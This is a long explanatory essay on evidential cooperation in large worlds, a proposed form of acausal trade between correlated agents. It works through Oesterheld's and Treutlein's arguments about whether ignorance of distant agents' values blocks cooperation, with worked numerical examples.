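# The values of agents with correlated decisions, and what they can gain by trading

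## How agents who cannot communicate might still trade

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposed form of trade between agents who can never meet, exchange messages or affect one another. Each agent does something for the others' values as well as its own, because doing so is evidence that agents elsewhere who reason alike are doing the same. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) sets out the idea at length under its older name, multiverse-wide superrationality. The idea draws on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and on cosmology, because the trading partners would live in regions that no signal from Earth can reach. The field is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the research group that published the paper, does not currently count the subject among its research priorities, according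 to CLR's *Overview*.

Unlike ordinary buyers and sellers, agents in ECL cannot tell each other what they want, so they have to guess. Much of the disagreement about ECL is over how well they can guess and how much they lose when they guess badly.

### The donation game

Discussions of the subject usually start with a game from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), which Oesterheld retells with simpler payoffs. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while replying D gives the sender $5. The game is played once, and every player cares only about their own bank balance. The organiser has chosen people who think in similar ways about puzzles like this one, and tells them so in the letter.

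| Your reply | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

D earns you $5 more than C, whichever column is the real one. This is also true when only some of the others cooperate. If *k* of them do, you get 2*k* dollars for C and 2*k* + 5 for D.

Causal decision theory is the view that agents should judge an act only by what it causes. Your reply has no effect on anyone else's, so a causal decision theorist sends in D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the principle as aiming at good outcomes rather than mere signs of them. But if all twenty people follow this advice, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each.

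Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. If the other players think as you do, then your choosing C is some evidence that they will choose C too. Let *p* be the probability that any given player cooperates if you cooperate, and *q* the probability that they cooperate if you defect. The nineteen other players would give you $38 in total if they all cooperated, so you can expect 38*p* dollars from C and 38*q* + 5 from D. C is therefore better when *p* − *q* is greater than 5/38, or roughly 0.13. If each of the others is 60% likely to cooperate if you do and 40% likely if you don't, C is worth $22.80 and D $20.20. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, C is worth $20.90 and D $22.10.

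Players' decisions can be correlated even if the players are not copies of one another, although copies are the clearest case. Two exact copies in identical circumstances cannot choose differently if their decisions are deterministic, so the only possible outcomes are those in which both make the same choice. Near-copies who differ in a childhood memory or in how well they play basketball are almost as likely to choose alike. The correlation weakens as players accumulate differences that affect the reasoning behind their choice.

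Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. He compared it to two schoolchildren in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but a child who gets 39 learns what the other will write, assuming both divide correctly. In Hofstadter's version, the players' decisions are linked because all the players are rational and know this about one another. Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on the players having similar ways of deciding, since there is no organiser to certify that distant strangers are rational.

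A player can't count on getting the $43 by defecting while everyone else cooperates, because her decision to defect is evidence that the others will defect too. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the rule of cooperating unless your name is Dennis. Nobody else shares his reasons for exempting Dennis, but the other nineteen players share the general form of his reasoning, which would lead Dana, for example, to conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana. Similarly, cooperating on superrational grounds is no evidence about what people will do if they have never heard of superrationality or dismiss it, because they don't share that reasoning.

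Hofstadter ran a version of the game for a 1983 column in *Scientific American*. He wrote to twenty friends, offering each of them $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Several of the six gave reasons unrelated to the argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. This evidence is anecdotal, but it gives little support to the idea that one person's superrational choice is strong evidence about the choices of other clever people. Oesterheld does not expect strong correlations in practice either, and his case depends on there being a great many weak ones.

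It also depends on a disputed theory of choice. In a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% took the evidential side. Theories other than evidential decision theory could also support this kind of trade. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, names functional decision theory, a newer rival, and some revised forms of causal decision theory. But the argument requires one of these theories or a similar one, so it gives no reason to trade to anyone who is certain that they are all wrong.

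### Why the size of the universe matters

In the donation game, each other player who cooperates adds $2 to your payoff, so the required *d* falls as the number of players grows. With nineteen others it is 5/38, and with a million others it is 5/2,000,000, or 0.0000025. A correlation too weak to justify cooperating in a group of twenty could therefore be enough in a much larger one.

Oesterheld doubts that the argument has much application on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and there are not very many people. Some cosmological theories imply far more agents. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" loosely, for any physical picture that contains a vast number of agents, most of them out of reach. The least exotic is a single, spatially infinite universe, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular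 cosmological model of the day. Another is eternal inflation, a theory on which many universes form with different physical constants. A third is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in the informal polls that Oesterheld cites. ECL requires only that one such picture be right.

Someone who is unsure whether the universe is large, and gives it a 50% chance, say, also has a prudential reason to plan mainly for a large one. Their choice is evidence about far more agents if the universe is large, so the choice matters more in that case. Oesterheld points out that this argument fails for some values. A person who wants to raise the *average* welfare of everyone in existence would have more influence in a small universe, and should perhaps plan for that one.

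In his example, 99.99% of agents make decisions that are uncorrelated with yours, perhaps because they have never considered the question. That leaves a billion correlated agents, meaning agents whose decisions are evidence about one another's because they reason alike. If your cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more cooperators than if you had defected.

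This argument can seem to rely on a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighing everything else. Oesterheld replies that if a box holds a million balls, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be nearly sure that the box contains many blue balls. Likewise, a small chance of shifting each of many agents makes it nearly certain that you shift some of them. This reply requires the agents' decisions to be mostly independent. If all billion agents always decided alike, there would be a 1% chance of shifting all of them and a 99% chance of shifting none, so the objection would apply again.

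### Trading in values instead of money

Few distant agents will want dollars, so to apply the game to them, Oesterheld replaces bank balances with value systems. A value system is what an agent wants the world to be like. Where numbers are needed, a utility function scores each way the world could go.

An agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering might live in a place where very little suffering is left. She can remove the rest, which is worth 1 unit to her, or she can build a society whose members live happily, make art, do science and treat each other well. Such a society is worth nothing extra to her but 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. (The units assume that we can compare utility between agents, a difficult assumption that Oesterheld makes provisionally.) Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares about art and about things being interesting. Her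 world already has most of what could interest her, but it also has wars, loneliness and suffering wild animals, because nobody made relieving them a priority. She could relieve much of this while giving up little of what she values.

The art lover and the suffering reducer will never observe each other. If each pursues her own goal, each gets only a little more of something she already has plenty of. If each pursues the other's goal instead, and the art lover's numbers mirror the suffering reducer's, each gives up 1 and receives 100. Gains from trade are the amount by which each agent is better off, by its own values, than if every agent served only its own values. In this example they come from diminishing returns, since additional effort achieves least when a goal is already nearly complete.

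Oesterheld also gives a general calculation. Suppose *n* agents make perfectly correlated decisions and have goals that neither help nor hinder one another. Each can produce either *b* units for its own values or *c* units for each of *k* agents drawn at random from the group. If you serve your own values, everyone else does the same, and you get *b*. If you help others, they all do too, and each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of drawing you, so you can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc* units. Helping is better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*.

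The result does not depend on the size of the group, and it gives your own values no special weight. When *k* is 1, you should help a stranger whenever you can do more for the stranger's values than for your own. Real agents would not be in such symmetrical positions, and Oesterheld offers the result only as an illustration.

Knowledge of others' values matters because it affects *c*. In the donation game, everyone knew that the others wanted money, and in the story of the two agents, the figure of 100 was given. A real agent would have to estimate it. If she builds a society of artists in a universe where hardly anyone cares about art, she has given up her 1 unit and produced almost nothing that others value, although a big enough gap between *c* and *b* allows for some mistakes. Her choice is also evidence that agents elsewhere are misjudging her values in much the same way.

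The gains from trade also depend on what the other agents value. In the donation game, you gained nothing from anyone else's defection, but in a large universe some of the correlated agents may want exactly what you want, and when they serve their own values they serve yours. If you instead help agents with other values, that is evidence that those who share your values are doing the same, and you lose their help. In Treutlein's model, what an agent achieves for itself in its own region becomes negligible once the number of agents is large. Its decision then depends on its beliefs about how many of the others have which values and circumstances, and an agent certain that all the others are just like itself has nobody to trade with.

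With more than two parties, "help the others" needs a more exact meaning. Oesterheld proposes that each cooperator maximise a compromise utility function in its own region. This function is a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, and they must somehow choose the same weights without communicating.

### What a trading partner has to be like

Not every agent can take part. Oesterheld gives five conditions, all of them necessary.

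1. The agent cares about states of the world, and not only about its own actions or its own state of mind. A person whose whole ethics is a list of things never to do gains nothing from a stranger's help. Such people are probably rare. Only 23.6% of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey leaned towards consequentialism, the view that judges acts by their results, yet 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. People who refuse to lie also tend to dislike lying by others, and that is a preference about the world which somebody else can serve.

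2. It cares about what happens in distant places where other cooperators may live. Human behaviour is only mildly encouraging on this point. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond, while they give rather little to charity and prefer local causes when they do give.

3. Others can work out its values in enough detail to act on them. Oesterheld does not ask for a complete description. Most people could not give one of their own values, and they still manage to help each other.

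4. Others have the power to help it. Oesterheld invents the Namuhs, who care about nothing except their own species and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. They may be excellent decision theorists, but there is nothing anyone here can do for them. He also imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want only new and interesting theorems. Helping them would be possible in principle, but they would probably find first anything that we could prove.

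5. Helping leaves both sides better off. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, with a hundred tons of steel each, have no reason to trade, because every ton spent on the other's product is a ton lost to one's own. Oesterheld thinks such cases are unusual. Most resources suit some goals better than others, and many goals are compatible: the members of a society can be happy and virtuous at once.

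ECL does not require any particular pair of agents to help each other. An agent may have good reason to help a cooperator who can do nothing in return, because her help is evidence that others are following the same policy, including some who can benefit her but whom she cannot benefit. On Oesterheld's account, the beneficiary must still be a cooperator, since a policy of helping agents who play no part in the scheme does not bring help to her.

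### ECL and acausal trade

People often confuse ECL with acausal trade, a broader term for any exchange of benefits between agents with no causal contact, each acting on what it infers about the other. The term usually refers to mutual simulation, in which each agent has a detailed model of the other, such as its source code, and adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. The difficulty is an infinite loop, because to predict the second agent, the first must predict the second's prediction of the first, and so on. Researchers have shown that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes get out of this loop and cooperate.

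ECL avoids the loop because the agents' decisions are already correlated through their similarity. Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade that is much easier to apply. He recommends it to humans, whereas writers on mutual simulation mostly have superintelligent AIs in mind. However, an agent with a full model of its partner can examine that model to find out what the partner wants, whereas an agent in ECL has no particular partner in mind and can only form beliefs about the values of a whole population that it will never observe.

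Writers on ECL disagree about how much it matters that agents know little about those they would be trading with. Oesterheld thinks rough guesses about the values of distant cooperators are enough to make the trade worthwhile. In Treutlein's model, ignorance measurably reduces the gains, since an agent gains less from the trade when it gives less probability to the agents it would be trading with. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, and Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), argue more sceptically that our decisions correlate mostly with those of agents who already share our values, which would leave humans with little to trade.

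## The case that ignorance of others' values does not block cooperation

An agent who will never meet her trading partners can't ask them what they want, and Oesterheld accepts that her guesses will be rough. He thinks she should cooperate anyway, mainly because she doesn't know how common her own values are either, and so has no good reason to serve only those. A second reason is that help can benefit the recipient far more than it sets back the helper. If the difference is large enough, the policy is worthwhile even when many attempts to help fail.

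Suppose an agent can produce *b* for her own values, or *c* for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If she helps them, so does everyone else, and she can expect *k* gifts of *c* in return. Helping is therefore better for her when *kc* > *b*, and we can use this condition to work out how many gifts can fail before helping stops being better.

The number of gifts you can expect doesn't depend on the size of the group. If each helper picks three recipients from a group of 100, you have a 3% chance of being picked by each of 100 helpers, so you can expect three gifts. In a group of a million, you have a 0.0003% chance of being picked by each of a million helpers, so you can still expect three.

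Oesterheld himself calls the assumptions behind this unrealistic: every agent faces exactly the same choice, their decisions are perfectly correlated, and a gift to one agent is on average neutral for the rest. The calculation also leaves out ignorance of others' values, since it assumes that a helper always delivers *c*.

### What a wrong guess costs

We can represent ignorance by letting *g* be the probability that a helper guesses a recipient's values correctly. Suppose that a wrong guess neither helps nor harms the recipient. A gift is then worth *gc* on average, and helping is worthwhile when *kgc* > *b*. This extension is an illustration and does not come from Oesterheld's paper.

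If *k* is 1, *b* is 1, *c* is 10, and one guess in five is right, helping returns 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, twice what you would get by serving yourself. The advantage disappears only when accuracy falls to one guess in ten, or to one in a hundred if *c* is 100, as it was for the art lover and the suffering reducer.

Your return depends on *g* as a measure of how accurately other agents judge your values, because you receive their gifts. Your own accuracy about their values matters to you only as evidence of their accuracy about yours. Someone with very unusual values should therefore assume a lower *g* than someone with common values, however good she is at guessing what others want.

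Wrong guesses can also do harm. Oesterheld observes that many particular loyalties, such as support for Marxism, Islam or the United States, are no more common than their opposites. Someone who promoted one of these causes to benefit distant cooperators might displease as many of them as she pleased.

Suppose each wrong guess makes a cooperator lose *h* units. Everyone follows the same policy, so you suffer from other agents' mistakes as often as they suffer from yours. Your expected return from helping is *k*(*gc* − (1 − *g*)*h*). The table uses the same numbers as before, so helping is worthwhile only if it returns more than 1.

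| Harm from a wrong guess (*h*) | Return if one guess in five is right | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 28% |
| 10 | −6 | 55% |

The result flips when *h* is 1.25, where a wrong guess does only an eighth as much harm as a right guess does good. If the harm equals the benefit, more than 55% of guesses have to be right.

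In practice, some wrong guesses would be harmful and others harmless. An act that pleases 20% of cooperators, offends another 20% just as much, and leaves the rest indifferent has a return of zero. Choosing a more powerful act of the same sort doesn't help, because the harm grows along with the benefit. An act that pleases only 5% and offends nobody does better. So a low *g* does not defeat Oesterheld's case, provided that cooperators can avoid acts that many others would hate. This is one reason he favours concerns that many value systems share.

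Oesterheld's estimate of the gains is modest. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a later collection of answers to common objections, he thinks acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. The same multiplier would apply to the resources of agents who share his values and over whom he has strong non-causal influence. He gave the figure in conversation, and it has no published derivation.

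### Many weak correlations

Perfect correlation is the least realistic of the assumptions, and Oesterheld works out the two-agent case without it. Let *d* be the amount by which your cooperating raises the probability that the other agent cooperates (in the donation game, this was *p* − *q*). You give up *b* for an additional chance *d* of receiving *c*, so you expect to gain by cooperating when *dc* > *b*. If the other agent is 80% likely to do whatever you do, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and *c* must be more than 5/3 times *b*. If *d* is only 0.01, *c* must be more than 100 times *b*.

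Oesterheld answers by pointing to the number of agents. Even a one-percentage-point rise in the cooperation rate among a billion agents adds ten million cooperators. Far more agents are uncorrelated with you and may benefit without ever cooperating, but he doesn't see this as a problem because they don't reduce the help you can expect from the ten million.

But large numbers are not enough. If each cooperator helps one of the billion agents, you have a 1% chance of receiving one of the ten million additional gifts, so *c* must again be more than 100 times *b*. The donation game avoided this problem because each player who replied C paid all the others at once.

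Oesterheld's argument works if a gift to a value system benefits everyone who holds it, which is often the case. If you care about art wherever it exists, you gain from every society that makes art, and so does everyone else who cares about it. Suppose, in another example that is not Oesterheld's, that a tenth of the billion agents share your values. Each cooperator picks a value system at random, with probability equal to the share of agents who hold it, and produces *c* units for that system instead of *b* units for her own.

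If you cooperate, ten million more agents cooperate. About one million of them will pick your values, which brings you a million times *c*. But about one million of the ten million share your values and would otherwise have served them, so you also lose a million times *b*. Ignoring the single *b* that you give up yourself, you gain overall if *c* is greater than *b*. The weakness of the correlation doesn't affect this condition, because it reduces the gain and the loss equally. With uncertain guesses, the condition becomes roughly *gc* > *b*, as it was for perfectly correlated agents with one recipient each.

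This depends on *d* being the same for everyone, whatever they value. If agents who share your values respond more strongly to your choice than others do, you lose more and gain less. DiGiovanni and Buhler both think this is our situation.

#### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers can look like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Most people think you should keep the wallet and that the reasoning is flawed.

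Oesterheld thinks ECL differs from Pascal's mugging because its good outcome is likely, whereas the mugger's victim will almost certainly lose his wallet for nothing. In the box of a million balls, the expected number of blue balls is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. Similarly, if each of a billion agents has an independent 1% chance of being swayed, the number swayed will almost certainly be within 10,000 of ten million.

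*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes two ways your influence on a distant agent can be small. You may be certain to have a slight effect, in which case the effects add up across agents. Or you may have a small chance of changing the agent's decision. In that case, the comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair only if the chances are so strongly correlated that you probably influence nobody and have a tiny chance of influencing everybody.

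That could describe someone who is nearly certain of causal decision theory and cooperates only as a hedge. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) defend a form of hedging, arguing that for an altruist, the existence of correlated agents raises the stakes if evidential decision theory is true and makes no difference if causal decision theory is. If there are enough such agents, someone torn between the theories should act on the evidential one. Their argument assumes that she doesn't find one theory much more probable than the other, so it doesn't cover someone who gives the evidential theory one chance in a billion.

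Whether the independence assumption is reasonable depends on what you are unsure about. You may not know which agents will be distracted or will weigh the argument differently from you, but these uncertainties average out over a billion agents. Other doubts apply to all the agents at once, such as whether human decisions are correlated with those of distant agents at all. If they aren't, your cooperating doesn't add any other cooperators. Someone who thinks this is 50% likely should expect a 50% chance that cooperating has no effect, however many agents there are. That is a real gamble, but the odds are far better than in Pascal's mugging.

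Guesses about values raise the same problem, which Oesterheld's blue-ball scenario does not address. A *g* of 0.2 could mean that one guess in five is right. It could also mean a 20% chance that everyone's method of guessing works and an 80% chance that it fails everywhere. Agents who reason alike might well make the same mistake. The expected return in the example is 2 either way, but in the second case you would most likely get nothing.

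A cautious agent might turn down the second gamble. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that an evidential decision theorist must maximise expected value, at least when making moral decisions and on plausible assumptions about the world. If he is right, she should treat the two gambles as equally good.

### How common are your own values?

Many people have told Oesterheld in private conversation that we know too little about other value systems to serve them. The general form of this objection, which he states in an appendix, is that we should never spend resources on values other than our own because we will never be sure enough how common any other value system is.

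His main reply is that we don't know how common our own values are elsewhere either, even though we know what they are. On his account, you best serve your own values by maximising the compromise utility function in your region. This function is a weighted sum in which your values are only one part, and you are unsure what goes into it. To justify serving your own values alone, you would have to be confident that they make up much of the sum, yet unable to say anything useful about the rest.

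Oesterheld concedes that if you had grown up on a planet where everyone had the same values, you would be justified in giving little weight to any other particular value system, even if you believed that others existed somewhere. But on Earth people care about many different things. Whatever your values are, some others are probably about as common here, and you have no reason in advance to assume that yours prevail elsewhere.

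He argues only against the conclusion that we should ignore other values entirely. Ignorance can still make a difference, because a value system with a large weight in the compromise can have little effect on our decisions if we are very unsure what it would recommend.

Human variety may be weaker evidence than this argument needs, because the compromise includes only agents whose decisions are correlated with yours. You are certainly one of them, so your values are one observation from the relevant population. Your neighbour has probably never thought about superrationality and may not belong to that population, so her values may be no evidence about it.

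One observation is weak evidence, however. Suppose there are ten value systems and you start with no idea how common each one is. The standard generalisation of Laplace's rule of succession gives an expected share of 2/11 to the system you have observed, your own, and 1/11 to each of the other nine. (This calculation is not Oesterheld's.) Your own values are then the best single guess, but you should still expect about 82% of cooperators to have different ones. If you then meet one cooperator who holds one of the other nine, that system and yours each have an expected share of 2/12.

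The rule assumes that you began with an open mind about how much cooperators agree. If you began by thinking that they probably all want the same thing, you could learn a lot about what they want from a single observation. The person from the uniform planet has good reason to start with that belief. We have less reason to, but the relevant evidence is how much values vary among people who accept superrational reasoning, and there are few of them to observe.

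Oesterheld gives the example of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik, who agree that decision theory should take non-causal considerations into account but have significantly different values. He also cites Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, in which answers to Newcomb's problem hardly predicted other views. The strongest correlations he reports are around 0.15, and he found no correlation with answers to the trolley problem that he considered strong enough to mention.

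Surveys of LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss decision theory, support this case less well. In 2012 and 2013, members who made the non-causal choice in Newcomb's problem outnumbered the others by about ten to one. But people in this and neighbouring communities are far more alike than people in general. Only a few per cent call themselves conservative, many are consequentialists, and they are unusually concerned about animals. Someone with these values might reasonably think that they are more common among cooperators than a conservative neighbour's values are.

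Oesterheld warns against reading too much into such a small sample. Computer users were quite unlike the general population in 1970 but no longer are. The first humans to accept superrational reasoning may also be unrepresentative of those who would accept it later, on Earth or elsewhere.

More generally, Oesterheld expects values to vary because decision theories are about how to achieve goals and do not supply the goals. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists, who play for hours of torturing a slave instead of for dollars. If they reason alike, each does best by cooperating, so learning to reason superrationally would lead to more torture without making them any kinder. Some moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, expect all rational agents to arrive at the same values eventually. If they were right, there would be little left to trade, but the example suggests that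 an agent can be good at making decisions without having good values. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated to some extent in practice, but he doubts that the correlation is strong enough to make much difference.

His reply therefore succeeds against the claim that we should serve only our own values, because even if we had good reason to think they were the most common, other values would still make up most of the compromise. But it does not show that a neighbour's values are at least as good a guess as our own at what the correlated agents value. Showing that would require knowing much more about who those agents are.

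### Acting without knowing what others want

Oesterheld admits that we cannot say what ECL recommends on mass surveillance, abortion, marijuana or the death penalty. But he argues that we can still help a wide range of cooperators without singling out any group.

#### Leaving it to those who will know more

Some of these actions don't require knowing others' values now, as long as somebody can learn them later. Examples are researching what those values are and how to weigh them, and spreading the idea of ECL. Oesterheld thinks that a cooperator who persuades two more people has already doubled her impact.

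He puts most emphasis on the people or machines that will make decisions after us. If humans build highly capable AI systems, we could try to program an estimate of the compromise into them, or make sure they reason well about decision theory and let them work out the compromise themselves. He sees several advantages in the second approach. The system could correct our mistakes, and if it discovered that there were no other agents, it could stop spending resources on them. With the first approach, if ECL turned out not to work, we would have built a machine that served the values of aliens and got nothing in return.

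*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* similarly recommends leaving the details to the future and, for now, doing things that probably help many cooperators without sacrificing much of what we value. On this view, preparing our successors to cooperate is itself a way of taking part. Not every civilisation that sincerely tries to do this will succeed, but all of them will benefit from the ones that do. The attempt has to be sincere, because a half-hearted one would be evidence of half-hearted attempts elsewhere.

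A reader commenting on the same piece doubts that trying now is enough. When your future self has to choose between her own values and someone else's, her choice is evidence about agents who are in her position and know what she knows by then, but it may not be evidence about agents in your position today. If it isn't, sincere preparation now would not guarantee that the trade happens later, and your successors would need their own reasons to go through with it.

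Leaving the question to our successors also works only if they can answer it. They will be no more able to observe the distant agents than we are, so they would have to do better by theory alone, for instance by understanding how evolution and culture produce values. Oesterheld expects our descendants to be smarter and so better at this, which seems likely, though it is hard to say how much intelligence alone could help.

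#### Using what little we know

Other actions rely on the few things we can already say with some confidence about others' values. Extraterrestrials probably care less than humans about the Bible or the United States, although in a large enough universe some will care about them a great deal. Many extraterrestrials probably want the preferences of certain other agents to be satisfied, such as innocent agents who can return a favour. Some humans probably share many evolved species' goals for distant places, and we could help these people achieve more.

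We may also be able to tell that someone's values are at one end of a scale. Utilitarians, for example, care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about other things as well. Oesterheld, who is mainly a utilitarian, concludes that it would be good to persuade utilitarians to take other things into account, though he says it's unclear what those things should be and how much they should count.

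This assumes less than it might seem to, because the direction of the average is easier to know than its position. If someone gives no weight to art, knowledge or tradition, and cooperators on average care about these things even slightly, then giving them a little weight is a step towards the average. The exception is something that as many cooperators hate as love, because its average weight could be zero or negative, and then the step would be useless or harmful.

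People whose civilisation already has values near the average have a different reason for restraint. Suppose you care more about suffering than most people do, and want everyone around you to care more about it too, at the expense of nature or happiness. Campaigning for this is evidence that cooperators elsewhere who care less than average about suffering are campaigning in the opposite direction, so the two efforts cancel out. Oesterheld compares this to a tug-of-war. You can see the case for stopping without knowing what anyone in particular wants, as long as you think others' values are spread out on both sides of yours.

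Conflicts on Earth offer another way to benefit distant cooperators. Suppose two groups have values that are equally common in the universe. If both groups cooperate, each gets 2 units, and if both fight, each gets 1. If only one fights, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An outsider who cares about neither group would normally have no reason to intervene. But if she takes part in ECL, she has reason to count both groups' gains, on behalf of the distant cooperators who share their values. The total is 4 if both groups cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she should encourage each to cooperate. She can see what both groups want, so she has to guess only that similar values exist elsewhere and that peace between the two would not harm cooperators with other values.

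## The case that uncertainty shrinks the gains, and by how much

So far, each agent has either helped others or served herself. In that case, if others become half as likely to judge her values correctly, and wrong guesses do no harm, their help is worth half as much to her. But agents can also choose how much to help. An agent who doubts that she has many trading partners will help less, and partners who doubt that there are many agents like her will do the same. In one version of Treutlein's model of ECL, halving an already small chance of meeting a partner cuts the gain to about a quarter.

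### What each agent believes about the rest

Each player in the model is a civilisation in its own region of the universe. Its type covers what it values and what it can do for each value system, including its own. A player knows only its own type, the number of players, and how likely each combination of types was at the outset.

The model represents uncertainty about values with *p*(*t′*|*t*), the probability that a player of type *t* gives to any other player being of type *t′*. This probability depends on the player's own type because a player's values can be evidence about other players' values. Suppose there are two types, with a 50% chance that one coin toss decides everyone's type and a 50% chance that a separate toss decides each player's type. A player of type 1 should think that any other player is of type 1 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. A player of type 2 should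 give the same 75% to type 2. Both started with the same information and reasoned correctly, but each thinks that any other player is three times as likely to share her type as to have the other one.

Treutlein includes doubts about whether other players reason alike in the probability assigned to each type of player. Anyone who agrees with DiGiovanni that our choices are mostly evidence about agents who share our values should therefore assign a high probability to their own type.

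Two assumptions keep the mathematics simple. Additive separability means that a player's total utility is the sum of what each player contributes to it. This holds for someone who wants total happiness to be high, but not for someone who wants average happiness to be high, because the value she places on one happy region depends on all the others. Anonymity means that players differ only in their types, so the region a player lives in doesn't matter.

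Let *u*(*t′*→*t*) be the value that a player of type *t′* produces for type *t*. If there are *n* players, someone of type *t* has an expected utility of

*u*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × *u*(*t′*→*t*)

where the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what she produces for her own values in her own region. The rest is what she expects from the other *n* − 1 players.

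When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player chooses between a selfish act, which produces 3 units for the player's own type and nothing for the other, and a shared act, which produces 2 units for both. The types are equally likely. Suppose that everyone makes the same choice. With two players, the selfish act gives you 3 units from yourself and an expected 1.5 from the other player, for a total of 4.5. The shared act gives you 2 + 2 = 4, so the selfish act is better. With ten other players, the selfish act gives you 3 + 15 = 18 and the shared act 2 + 20 = 22. Sharing loses you 1 unit from your own act but gains you 5 from the others. Sharing is better once there are four players in total, and with billions of players, the amount you produce for yourself is negligible.

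Treutlein notes one exception, which is when there are about as many types as players. You can then expect only a handful of players of any given type, however large the universe is, so what you produce could still be a noticeable part of the total.

### When a type gains from a compromise

Suppose that the default policy *a* has every player serving its own values, and that *b* is some compromise. Players of type *t* gain from moving to *b* if their expected utility is higher under *b* than under *a*. To get a usable condition, drop the first term of the formula, divide what remains by *n* − 1, and put the player's own type on one side and all other types on the other. The compromise is then worthwhile for type *t* if

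Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × [*u*ᵇ(*t′*→*t*) − *u*ᵃ(*t′*→*t*)] ≥ *p*(*t*|*t*) × [*u*ᵃ(*t*→*t*) − *u*ᵇ(*t*→*t*)]

where the sum now runs over the other types only. (The summary at the front of Treutlein's paper swaps the two policies on the left-hand side. This version agrees with the derivation in the body.)

The left-hand side is what you gain when players of other types compromise. The right-hand side is what you lose when players of your own type compromise, because they then do less for the values you share. You weight each amount by how common you think the players behind it are.

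In the example with the shared act, the other type adds 2 units by sharing and your own type gives up 1. If *p* is the probability you assign to your own type, sharing is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 2 ≥ *p* × 1, that is, when *p* is at most two thirds. If you think 60% of players are like you, you expect to gain 0.8 and lose 0.6. If you think 75% are, you expect to gain 0.5 and lose 0.75, so you do better to turn the compromise down.

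Probability and power count equally on the left-hand side. A type that seems ten times rarer than another is just as good a partner if each of its members can do ten times as much for you. But a type you are certain doesn't exist can't benefit you.

A compromise that satisfies the condition for every type is also a dependency equilibrium, a concept Treutlein takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their choices are correlated, and each chooses an act that is best given what it indicates about the others' choices. Players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium ignore this evidence, so the only Nash equilibrium in Treutlein's model has everyone serving themselves. A great many compromises are dependency equilibria, and the gain depends on which one the players adopt. Treutlein's examples use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises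 the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise.

### Rare values can still trade

Treutlein's next example shows that people with rare values can still have a lot to gain, provided everyone agrees about how rare those values are.

Each player has one unit of resources, and the value it produces for a type is the square root of what it spends on that type. Spending a quarter of its resources on a type therefore produces half as much value as spending all of them. Three quarters of the players are type 1 and one quarter are type 2. Learning its own type doesn't change a player's beliefs about anyone else's, so both types expect these proportions.

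If everyone serves their own values, type 1 gets 0.75 and type 2 gets 0.25, where 1 is what a type would get if every player in the universe served its values. Under the compromise, type 1 gets about 0.92 and type 2 about 0.39. These are gains of roughly 23% and 55%, so the rarer type gains proportionally more.

These payoffs imply that players of both types spend about 85% of their resources on type 1's values and 15% on type 2's. A type 2 player gives up most of her own region, but the three quarters of players who used to do nothing for her now spend 15% on her values. The first 15% of a player's resources produces 39% of the value that all of them would.

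Now suppose instead that each type believes that its own members make up three quarters of the players, as in the example with the coins. A type 1 player has exactly the same beliefs about others as she had before. She still expects 75% of them to be of type 1 and 25% to be of type 2. But her gain falls from 23% to 5.4%, because type 2 players now think that type 1 is rare, and they spend only 10% of their resources on it instead of 85%. (Some of this drop is due to the bargaining solution, which gives the commoner type more weight when everyone agrees that it is commoner. With equal weights, the gain of 23% would have been about 17%.)

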